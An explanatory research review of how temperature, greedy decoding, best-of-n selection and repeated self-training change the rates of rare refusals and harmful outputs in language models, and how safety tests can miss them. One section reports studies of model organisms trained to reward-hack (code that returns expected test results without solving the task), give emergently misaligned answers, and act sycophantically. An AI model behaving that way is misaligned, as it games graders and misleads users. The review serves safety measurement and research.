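In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often a model changes its decision on the same request. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose five responses at a given temperature did not all receive the same label.

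| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Responses varied even at temperature 0, which should give the same response every time. All five responses were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama, but for only 17.6% with Qwen2.5. The variation probably arises because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. The judge was also inconsistent. It assigned mixed labels to 9 of the 154 sets of five identical Qwen2.5 responses. The 7.8% therefore combines variation in the model's outputs with variation in the judge's labels.

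More frequent label changes did not mean that a larger share of responses was harmful. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen's other figures imply a rate of about 6% across all four temperatures. Larsen warns that some high-temperature responses may have been too incoherent to count as compliance, so the lower rate may not reflect safer behaviour.

The consistency of responses to the same prompt varied widely by type of request. Requests for copyrighted text had a compliance rate of 45.9%, and for 89.3% of them fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm had labels this inconsistent. Greedy decoding can change the harm rate most on requests where compliance is close to 50%, and here those were mostly requests whose harmfulness is open to dispute.

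### Refusals above temperature 1

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, studied higher temperatures using seven open models and 2,650 prompts, of which 1,300 called for a refusal and the rest for an answer. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they drew ten samples at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. At temperature 2, an average of 91.9% of the samples were still coherent refusals.

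Much of the loss occurred above the temperature that commercial chat models use. On WildJailbreak, one of the three data sets, Llama-3.1-8B kept 98.5% of its greedy refusals at temperature 1, 97.5% at 1.5 and 92.1% at 2. Its figures on the other two were similar. A lost refusal may also have been replaced by incoherent text, or by a proper answer to a harmless question that the model wrongly refused under greedy decoding, rather than by a harmful answer.

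Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of refused prompts had at least one coherent non-refusal among ten samples at temperature 2. If each sample independently had an 8.1% chance of not being a refusal, 57% of prompts would have at least one non-refusal. The observed figures are lower because the non-refusals were concentrated on certain prompts, or because many were incoherent and so were not counted.

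Howard and colleagues also looked at prompts that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. The last column of the table shows how often samples for these prompts were harmful at temperature 2.

| Model | Greedy refusals kept on WildJailbreak, $T = 2$ | Harmful samples where the greedy answer was harmless, $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.7% | 1.15% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.0% | 0.72% |
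| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.0% | 0.74% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 93.2% | 1.03% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.3% | 1.13% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94.9% | 0.85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1% | 1.40% |

Qwen3.8-27B kept the fewest refusals but had nearly the lowest harm rate in the last column, so one measure does not predict the other.

At rates of 0.72% to 1.40%, a million answers to such prompts would include 7,200 to 14,000 harmful outputs. These rates overstate the net effect of sampling because every prompt in this group had a harmless greedy answer, so sampling could only add harm. A full comparison would also include prompts with harmful greedy answers, where some samples may be harmless.

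### The wording of refusals

In the earlier example with 18 helpful openings, greedy decoding always returned a rare refusal because every refusal began the same way. Howard and colleagues found that real refusals can be nearly as uniform. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful prompts, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I".

This supports only half of the example. The 91 refusals were greedy outputs, which always follow the most probable wording, so sampled refusals may be more varied. At temperature 2, 43% of samples for refused prompts differed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens, and about half of those were refusals with different wording. The count also does not show that Qwen2.5 would have answered any of these prompts in most samples, which would have to be true for greedy decoding to amplify refusals.

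### Removing rare harm and rare refusals

Suppose a model refuses one dangerous request in 99% of samples and answers it harfully in 1%, and these rates are reversed for another request. If each response depends on a choice between two opening words, decoding changes the harm rates as follows.

| Method | Harm rate where refusal is usual | Harm rate where compliance is usual |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at $T = 1$ | 1% | 99% |
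| Sampling at $T = 0.5$ | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Majority vote, $n = 5$ | 0.001% | 99.999% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

Under greedy decoding, the model always refuses the first request and never refuses the second, which it would occasionally refuse under sampling. More refusals are lost when the model is less certain. If it complies 60% of the time, greedy decoding raises the harm rate from 60% to 100%. Greedy decoding can also remove warnings. If a model warns about a dangerous dose in 30% of its answers, and the warning depends on one token, no user sees it under greedy decoding.

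The results for Llama-3.1-8B provide some evidence of the second effect. Howard and colleagues tested a method that returns the model's greedy output if it opens with a refusal, and otherwise samples a new answer at the chosen temperature. Llama correctly refused or answered 83.8% of WildJailbreak prompts at temperature 1 and 84.2% at temperature 1.5. The greedy refusals barely changed, so most of this small gain probably came from harmful prompts that Llama answers under greedy decoding but sometimes refuses when sampled.

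Refusal-gated decoding gives each prompt the safer of the greedy and sampling results. If the greedy output is a refusal, the refusal rate rises to 100%; otherwise it stays the same as under sampling, so rare refusals still occur. Across the seven models at temperature 2, the method raised the share of greedy refusals kept from 91.9% to 98.3%. It added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for prompts that the model did not refuse. It gives no extra protection on harmful prompts that the model answers under greedy decoding, and it always refuses harmless prompts that the model mistakenly refuses under greedy decoding.

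Best-of-n has no fixed direction: in the tests by Wachi and colleagues, it depended on the reward model.

### What a safety test can miss

A model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 will produce about 100 harmful outputs in a million. A test with 100 samples will find no harmful outputs about 99% of the time.

| Harm rate | Expected cases in a million outputs | Missed by 3 samples | Missed by 100 samples | Missed by 10,000 samples |
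|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 97% | 37% | almost never |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99.7% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99.97% | 99% | 37% |

If none of $n$ samples is harmful, a tester can rule out only harmful-output rates above about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. After 100 harmless samples, the rate could still be as high as 3%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless samples. These calculations apply to a single prompt. Harmless results on many prompts limit the average rate across them, but one of those prompts could still have a much higher rate.

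In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) drew one to five outputs per prompt from four small models and labelled each output with simple rules. More samples revealed more harmful behaviour, but most of the increase came from the first few. Luo and Gowda recommend about three samples per prompt.

Many harmful outputs can remain undiscovered even when the curve flattens between three and five samples. In invented model A, 1.3% of requests get a harmful output with one sample, 2.1% with three and 2.3% with five, but 74% do with 10,000. The first few samples reveal the requests that the model often answers harmfully. The much larger group of requests with a rate of 0.1% hardly affects the curve until there are hundreds of samples. Three samples may be enough to find frequent failures, but the results of Angell and colleagues show that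 many other failures can remain.

Larsen also suggests taking three samples per prompt at low temperatures, and more at higher ones, to find the label that most of a model's responses receive. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single response matched the majority label among five in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The majority label hides any behaviour that appears in a minority of responses, so a request that draws a harmful answer one time in five would usually count as refused.

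### Differences between test and deployment

Testing with greedy decoding misses rare harmful answers that appear when the released model runs at temperature 1, but testing at temperature 1 can also understate the harm under greedy decoding. A request that draws harmful answers 60% of the time in a test at temperature 1 may draw one every time for a customer who runs the model with greedy decoding.

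Larsen turned truncation off, while Howard and colleagues used the recommended settings for most models. For Qwen2.5-7B, these include a top-p threshold of 0.8, which removes the less likely of two tokens whenever its probability is 20% or less. A test without truncation could therefore find harmful answers or rare refusals that users of the recommended settings never see.

The recommended top-p of 0.9 truncated too little to keep Llama-3.1-8B coherent at high temperature. In a trial by Howard and colleagues, 99.97% of its outputs at temperature 2 were incoherent, so they switched to a different truncation rule. A harm rate measured at high temperature is therefore hard to interpret unless the truncation rule is also reported.

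Settings unrelated to decoding can have effects just as large. Beyer and colleagues ran one standard attack on Llama-3.1-8B under six configurations that differed in details such as numerical precision, prompt format and the system message. The attack's success rate ranged from 47% to 85% of prompts and was lowest without a system message. A tester has to match the product's whole configuration to predict what users will see.

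### Importance sampling

Estimating a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% by brute-force sampling takes around a million samples. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling, which draws from a second model that produces harmful outputs more often and then corrects for the difference between the two models.

If $P(y)$ is the probability of an output under the model being tested and $Q(y)$ its probability under the second model, the estimate from $k$ samples is

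$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here each $y_i$ comes from the second model, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. If the second model produces a harmful text 1,000 times as often as the tested model, each appearance of that text counts as 1/1,000 of a harmful output. The estimate is correct on average, provided the second model can produce every harmful output that the tested model can.

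Suppose the tested model has a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the second model has a rate of 20%, and every harmful output has the same ratio $P/Q$. With 500 samples from the second model, the estimate has a standard error of about 9% of the true rate. Sampling directly from the tested model would take more than a million samples to match that.

In practice the ratios vary, which makes the estimate less precise. Angell and colleagues use a modified copy of the tested model that refuses less often, and blend it with the original to keep the two similar. Their estimates generally agreed with brute-force results, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for two other faults, flattering agreement with the user and made-up facts.

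Importance sampling can fail without visible signs if the second model rarely produces one kind of harm. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the tested model's outputs is harmful. Half of these harmful outputs are detailed instructions, which the second model writes often, and half are subtle bad advice, which it writes once in a million outputs. About 1,999 out of every 2,000 tests with 500 samples will contain no subtle bad advice and will give an estimate of half the true rate. The remaining test will give an estimate of about 10%, which brings the average over all the tests up to the true rate.

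Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 brute-force samples and left out requests for which those samples contained no harm. Even ten harmful outputs in 10,000 samples are compatible with a true rate between 0.05% and 0.18%. The check therefore provides little evidence that the method is accurate for rates far below 1 in 10,000, such as the five in a trillion estimated for Phi-4. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models.

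### Predicting harm on new requests

Rates for individual requests can help to predict the worst case among requests that nobody has tested. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests with a harm rate of $\tau$ or less, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 99.9% of tested requests have a harm rate below 10%, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 new requests include at least one with a rate of 10% or more.

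Angell and colleagues tested this formula on 7,725 rewordings of the benchmark requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst case among the rest. The predictions were accurate. But each request had 25 rewordings, so a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both groups, and the test does not show how well the method predicts harm on new topics.

An earlier paper, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), made similar forecasts from the probability of a fixed harmful text written by hand. According to Angell and colleagues, the paper used this method because measuring the rate of the whole behaviour took too much computation. The probability of a single text can be far below the behaviour's rate, as in the ten-split example.

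### Collecting examples of rare behaviour

To fix a rare fault, a developer needs to see what it looks like as well as how often it occurs. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for producing examples of a rare behaviour in the proportions in which the model produces them. A good method makes the behaviour much more common while preserving the mixture of wordings within it.

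The benchmark's reference rates come from 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts, sampled from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, at temperature 1 without truncation. Simple text rules identified seven behaviours, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. Rates across the 21 tasks range from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with eight below 1 in 10,000. Even the rarest behaviour appeared about 500 times, enough to estimate its rate to within about 5%.

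The rate of a behaviour could vary widely between prompts. Chinese characters appeared in 10% of responses to a question about the mascot of the Tokyo Skytree and in 0.35% of responses to a request about image generation.

No method was accurate while using little compute. Writing a special system prompt or altering the model's internal activations took little compute, but the resulting examples were far from the true mixture, and using more than about 100,000 model runs hardly helped. Fine-tuning on real examples kept improving and caught up after about a million runs. However, it needs real examples first, and at a rate of 1 in 100,000, finding each one takes an average of 100,000 samples, which is the sampling the method is supposed to avoid.

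Xun and colleagues measured the accuracy of each substitute for genuine examples with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, limiting the contribution of any single response to 50. On one swearing task, the divergence was 3.1 for fine-tuning, 25.1 for the best system prompt and 50.0 for altered activations. A divergence of 25 means that genuine examples are typically about 70 billion times less probable under the substitute than under the true distribution. The altered activations mostly produced gibberish containing a swear word. A harm rate estimated from such examples would be unreliable, and methods with a lower divergence gave more accurate estimates.

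This result is compatible with the success of importance sampling on refusals. Angell and colleagues studied harmful answers to requests that models usually refuse, and reducing refusal makes those answers more likely. There may be no comparable way to make a model swear more often while preserving the contexts and wordings in which it occasionally swears anyway. In the benchmark, altering activations worked much better for some behaviours than for others.

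The benchmark uses a small model, responses of at most 50 tokens and behaviours that a text rule can recognise. Xun and colleagues also tested two behaviours that need a judge model, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens: directly encouraging suicide and falsely claiming to have a body. These behaviours occurred at rates of 2.2 and 8.6 in 10,000, well above those of the rarest tasks, but every method did worse on them than on the main benchmark.

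## Training a model on its own selected outputs

Decoding and selection leave a model's parameters unchanged, so a user can undo their effect by sampling from the same model without them. Once a developer has trained the model on the selected outputs, the user can no longer do this. If a five-sample vote lowers a behaviour's rate from 30% to 16% and the developer trains a new model on the winning answers, the new model's sampled rate is about 16%. Applying the same vote to the new model lowers the rate again, to about 3%.

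Developers often train models on their own selected outputs. In rejection sampling, they draw several outputs for each prompt, keep the best and fine-tune the model on those. Africa and Mani report that Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 were trained with this kind of selection. Best-of-n distillation trains a model to imitate best-of-n, so that a single sample is as good as the best of several. Google used a version by Sessa and colleagues to train its Gemma 1.1 models.

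### Repeated rounds

If each new model exactly reproduces the behaviour's rate among the selected outputs, we can calculate the rate after several rounds by applying the earlier formulas repeatedly. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves an idealised version of this assumption, in which training on next-token prediction recovers the distribution of the training texts if the model can represent it.

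| Selection method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, $n = 5$ | 0.3 | 0.163 | 0.033 | 0.0004 | below $10^{-9}$ |
| Majority vote, $n = 5$ | 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.813 | 0.952 | 0.999 |
| Sampling at $T = 0.5$, one two-way choice | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.00015 | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | below $10^{-15}$ |
| Best-of-4, behaviour always scores highest | 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.149 | 0.474 | 0.924 |

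A single vote among five samples changes a 60% behaviour only slightly, but four rounds of training make it almost universal.

For best-of-n there is a simple rule. One round raises $F(s)$, the probability that a sample scores $s$ or less, to the power $n$. Each further round does the same, so after $M$ rounds the probability is

$$F(s)^{n^M}$$

Sessa and colleagues use this fact to replace one round that needs many samples per prompt with several rounds that each need few. Four rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to a single round of best-of-256. Keeping $n$ small therefore limits amplification only within a round. At $n = 2$, a behaviour's rate can at most double in each round, but eight rounds are also equivalent to best-of-256.

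The first round can also change a behaviour's rate in the opposite direction from later rounds. In the earlier example of a 1% behaviour that usually scores lowest but occasionally scores highest, one round of best-of-4 lowers the rate to 0.4%. The next three rounds raise it to 1.6%, 6.2% and 22.6%.

### Where the assumption fails

A fine-tuned model may not match its training data closely, especially if rejection sampling supplies fewer than the roughly 3,000 examples that Skobelev and colleagues' models needed.

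A small data set also cannot represent very low rates. After three votes, the behaviour that started at 30% has a rate of 0.04%, so 1,000 winning answers would probably include no examples of it. How often the next model shows the behaviour would then depend on how it generalises from other examples, and the softmax would keep the rate above zero.

The rule for repeated best-of-n also requires the scorer to rank outputs the same way every time. A separate reward model can do this, but a model that scores its own outputs may rank them differently as training changes it.

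Sessa and colleagues found some evidence that the effects accumulate. On a summarisation task, repeated distillation with $n = 2$ or $n = 4$ kept raising the reward after single distillations of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16 had levelled off. When they trained Gemma 7B with repeated best-of-2, its divergence from the reference model grew linearly. Repeating best-of-$n$ exactly would also give roughly linear growth, since the usual formula for the divergence gives about $M \log n - 1$ after $M$ rounds when $M$ is large. These experiments did not track the rate of any particular behaviour.

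### Four faults and seven training methods

Africa and Mani tracked particular behaviours in a study of consistency training, which teaches a model to agree with itself across different samples or versions of a prompt. They built 108 model organisms by training each of four faults into seven open models. They used five random seeds for each of the five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and one seed for each of the two models with 70 billion.

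Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, for example by writing code that returns the expected test results without solving the problem. Emergent misalignment means that training on one narrow kind of bad answer, here risky financial advice, leads to harmful answers on unrelated questions. In the spurious correlation condition, the models learned to rate a restaurant review as positive because it mentioned ambiance. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user who is wrong. To produce it, Africa and Mani used about 20 arithmetic examples in which the assistant confirmed a user's correct answer, then tested the models on users with wrong answers.

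Five of the seven methods generate new answers to held-out prompts and fine-tune the faulty model on them:

- Self-confidence draws three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability.
- Diverse decoding takes one answer each from greedy decoding, top-p sampling and beam search, and keeps the one that a separate ranking model scores highest.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with what the model answers when asked to reason step by step or to reply in a structured format.
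- Self-refinement has the model revise its own draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model write one answer and attach a score to it.

The remaining two methods train a model to treat a prompt with a misleading cue like the same prompt without it. Bias-augmented consistency training matches the model's outputs across the two prompts, while activation consistency training matches its internal activations.

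The table shows the average change in each fault's rate, in percentage points, for the smaller models. The last two methods are controls.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
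| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Bias-augmented training | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Activation training | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Control: one greedy answer | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Control: external reward model | −6.2 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| *Average starting rate* | *76.1%* | *18.0%* | *40.3%* | *77.6%* |

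Across the seven methods and all model sizes, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment in 72%, the spurious correlation in 50% and sycophancy in 25%. Results varied widely between runs. For example, diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by an average of 27.7 points, with a standard deviation of 28.6. The significance tests treat every run as independent, although several methods started from the same faulty model, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the very small p-values indicate.

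The largest reductions may partly reflect damage to the models, since a model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to exploit a grading scheme. After bias-augmented and activation training, the models scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. The five methods that generate answers left scores at about 52%. However, a second table, arranged by base model, lists much lower scores for those five methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

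Training also affected behaviour that Africa and Mani had not targeted. The average harmfulness score on StrongREJECT, the benchmark of harmful requests that Angell and colleagues used, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

In the two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking instead increased in all 10 runs, by 23 points on average. Emergent misalignment fell in all 10 of its runs. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may exploit tasks more coherently, but the 10 runs for each fault started from only two faulty models.

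### How much of the effect came from selection

Africa and Mani attribute most of the reduction in reward hacking and emergent misalignment to training on self-generated answers, and little to how a method selects them. The best evidence is that their control, training on a single greedy answer per prompt, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, compared with an average of 9.1 for the five answer-generating methods. Diverse decoding is an exception, since it reduced reward hacking significantly more than the control did.

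The same study also varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 for reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B. With one candidate there is nothing to select, yet reward hacking fell by between 14.6% and 22.0%, depending on the method. With 16 candidates it fell by only 7.3% to 9.8%. It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or relative reductions. In a related test, reward hacking fell by 39.0% from the same starting rate of 22.8%, which would be impossible in percentage points. In either unit, the fall was smaller with 16 candidates than with one.

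This result contradicts the assumption behind the repeated-rounds table that a model trained on its own unselected samples should keep the same rate. Africa and Mani explain the result by saying that the generated answers differ as a whole from the model's normal outputs, but with one candidate the two should differ little, apart from the effects of temperature and truncation. The extra fine-tuning may itself have weakened the fault, especially if the new training prompts were unlike the test questions. Africa and Mani acknowledge that they lack a full causal explanation.

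Replacing half of the generated answers with answers from a Llama 8B model without the fault roughly doubled the reduction in reward hacking. Answers from the stronger Llama 70B model almost eliminated the reduction.

For sycophancy, Africa and Mani argue that selection does cause the increase, because the greedy control lowered the average rate by 0.7 points while four of the five answer-generating methods raised it. The evidence is weak because only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control in a direct comparison ($p = 0.042$), and self-refinement and self-rewarding do not choose between candidates. Sycophancy also fell in only 30% of the control runs.

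Selecting with the external reward model is the closest test of ordinary rejection sampling. One round of this selection had a small but fairly consistent effect on sycophancy, which fell in only 2 of 20 runs and rose by 1.5 points on average.

The wording of the behaviours may also matter. Africa and Mani found that sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. Methods that rank answers by log-probability, such as self-confidence, favour fixed wording. This cannot be the whole explanation, because activation training, which does not rank answers, increased sycophancy the most.

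### Dependence on the starting rate

Reward hacking and sycophancy started at almost the same average rate, 76.1% and 77.6%, but moved in opposite directions, so the starting rate alone did not determine the direction. If training on greedy answers worked like greedy decoding of a two-way choice, both rates should have risen towards 100%.

The starting rate limited the size of the change. Emergent misalignment started at 18.0%, so reductions of 17.2 and 17.5 points nearly eliminated it. Africa and Mani did not train the same fault into models at several rates, which would directly test the effect of the starting rate.

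An earlier result suggests that the effect of training on a single fault can depend on how common the fault was at the start. Africa and Mani cite a finding by Irpan and colleagues that consistency training reduced sycophancy in ordinary aligned models. Africa and Mani explain the difference from their own results by noting that those models usually answered honestly when a prompt had no misleading cue, whereas their own faulty models were already sycophantic. In both cases, training would have reinforced the model's usual behaviour. Similarly, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the organisms built from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it by 0.2 points in those built from the instruction-tuned version.

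### Repeated training with beam search and top-p sampling

Model outputs can also enter training data without deliberate selection, when developers collect web text that contains them. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) simulated this by repeatedly adding new human examples and model outputs to a data set and retraining the model on all of it.

In the text experiments, GPT-2 was fine-tuned to complete sentences from a collection chosen because its sentences vary in toxicity. Training started with 20,000 human completions, and each round added 5,000 examples, 80% of them written by the model. One series of rounds used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, and the other used beam search with a width of 10.

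| After 13 rounds | Top-p, before | Top-p, after | Beam search, before | Beam search, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

Taori and Hashimoto found that beam search made completions more repetitive with each retraining, but it reduced toxicity. They measured repetition by counting quotation marks, because repetitive completions often contained many of them. Only a minority of the human completions, about 23%, were toxic, so the first model already produced less toxicity than its training data, and its outputs diluted the toxic examples in the data used to train later models.

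Under top-p sampling, the toxicity rate stayed stable even though the training data changed. If 14.5% of the model's completions were toxic throughout, the toxic share of the training set fell from 23% to about 18%. Taori and Hashimoto note that later models matched their data more closely because the data set was larger, which offset some of the decline.

They then trained the beam search model for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its training examples. A model that memorises varied examples can behave like a sampler across many prompts, even if it always returns its most probable output for each. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the model became much worse at predicting new text. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 32 to 599.

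### A limit on the change from feedback

Taori and Hashimoto also prove a bound on how far a behaviour's rate can move. Suppose each round adds $m$ human examples and $k$ model outputs, and a model's output rate always stays within $\delta$ of the rate in its training data. The output rate then never moves further from the human rate than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Suppose the model's rate is off by $b$ at steady state. Only the model's share of the training data contains this error, so the data are off by $\frac{k}{m+k}b$. The model adds at most $\delta$, so $b \le \frac{k}{m+k}b + \delta$, which rearranges to the bound $b \le \frac{m+k}{m}\delta$. This bound is $5\delta$ when model outputs make up 80% of the data and $2\delta$ when they make up 50%.

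Plain sampling from an accurate model keeps $\delta$ small, but choosing the most probable output may not. In an image-labelling experiment, women made up about 70% of the people in certain categories, but the first model labelled 90% as women, so $\delta$ was about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the share labelled as women was 97% when 80% of the labels came from models and 95% when half did. Even with equal numbers of human and model labels, the bound on the error was 40 points. A rate that starts at 70% can rise by only 30 points, so the bound did not limit the increase.

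The increase in quotation marks under beam search also exceeded the predicted bound. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated $\delta$ from the first model only, with no guarantee that later models would be as accurate.

### Losing rare outputs by chance

Rare behaviours can disappear even if every model uses plain sampling without selection. If a behaviour has a rate of 0.1%, a set of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. If the next model is trained only on such a set and gives no probability to anything it has not seen, the behaviour is permanently lost.

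Riis calls this process drift and distinguishes it from selection. Drift does not change a behaviour's expected rate, because chance gains and losses balance on average, but it does change the rate in any one series of models. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that with a fixed number of outputs per round, the rate eventually reaches 0% or 100%. A behaviour that starts at 1% disappears in 99% of such series and ends up in every output in the other 1%.

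The speed of the loss depends on how many examples the original data contained. Suresh and colleagues prove that an item with $\lambda$ original examples survives $k$ rounds with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-\lambda/k}$$

A behaviour with 10 original examples has at least a 63% chance of surviving 10 rounds and at least a 9.5% chance of surviving 100. With 10,000 original examples, it is practically certain to survive 100 rounds. By contrast, two rounds of five-sample voting would reduce a behaviour's frequency from 0.1% to less than one in $10^{20}$, whatever the size of the data set.

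A model can end up putting all its probability on a single output, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse. According to Suresh and colleagues, the paper's analysis implies that total collapse takes on the order of a million rounds when each round produces a million tokens, so individual rare words are lost long before then.

Riis, like Suresh and colleagues, studies simple models that count words or short word sequences. In a test on Wikipedia text, the survival formula predicted the number of surviving sequences well. Riis repeatedly retrained a model of three-word sequences on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and found that rare sequences vanished first, which made the prose more generic. A stock phrase could therefore disappear while all its words remain in use.

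Neural language models may lose rare outputs more slowly because the softmax never assigns a probability of zero. However, LeBrun and colleagues found that models trained on another model's samples underestimate the probability of rare sequences, which may speed up the loss.

### Adding human data

Fresh human data can bring a lost behaviour back. If people show the behaviour 0.1% of the time, every 10,000 human examples added in a round will include about 10 of it. Suresh and colleagues cite experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which combining original and generated data avoided collapse in several kinds of model. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that later analyses found the severity of collapse to depend on strong assumptions, and that more realistic training may make collapse less severe.

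Human data is less effective against strong selection. Suppose a share $h$ of each round's training data is new human text with a behaviour rate of $p_0$, and the rest consists of selected outputs. If $f$ is the formula for the selection method, the rate changes as follows:

$$p_{t+1} = h\,p_0 + (1-h)\,f(p_t)$$

When voting suppresses a behaviour, the human examples keep its frequency from falling below $h p_0$. With 20% human data, five-sample voting reduces the frequency from 30% to about 6%, instead of almost zero.

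The table shows where the rate settles for a behaviour that people show 1% of the time and that always scores highest under best-of-4.

| Human share of each round's data | Long-run rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 80% | 3.3% |

Best-of-4 multiplies a small rate by almost 4, so it keeps growing unless selected outputs make up less than a quarter of the data. For best-of-16, the limit is one sixteenth. A share of human data that is more than enough to prevent chance losses can therefore be far too small to stop a reward model from amplifying a rare behaviour.
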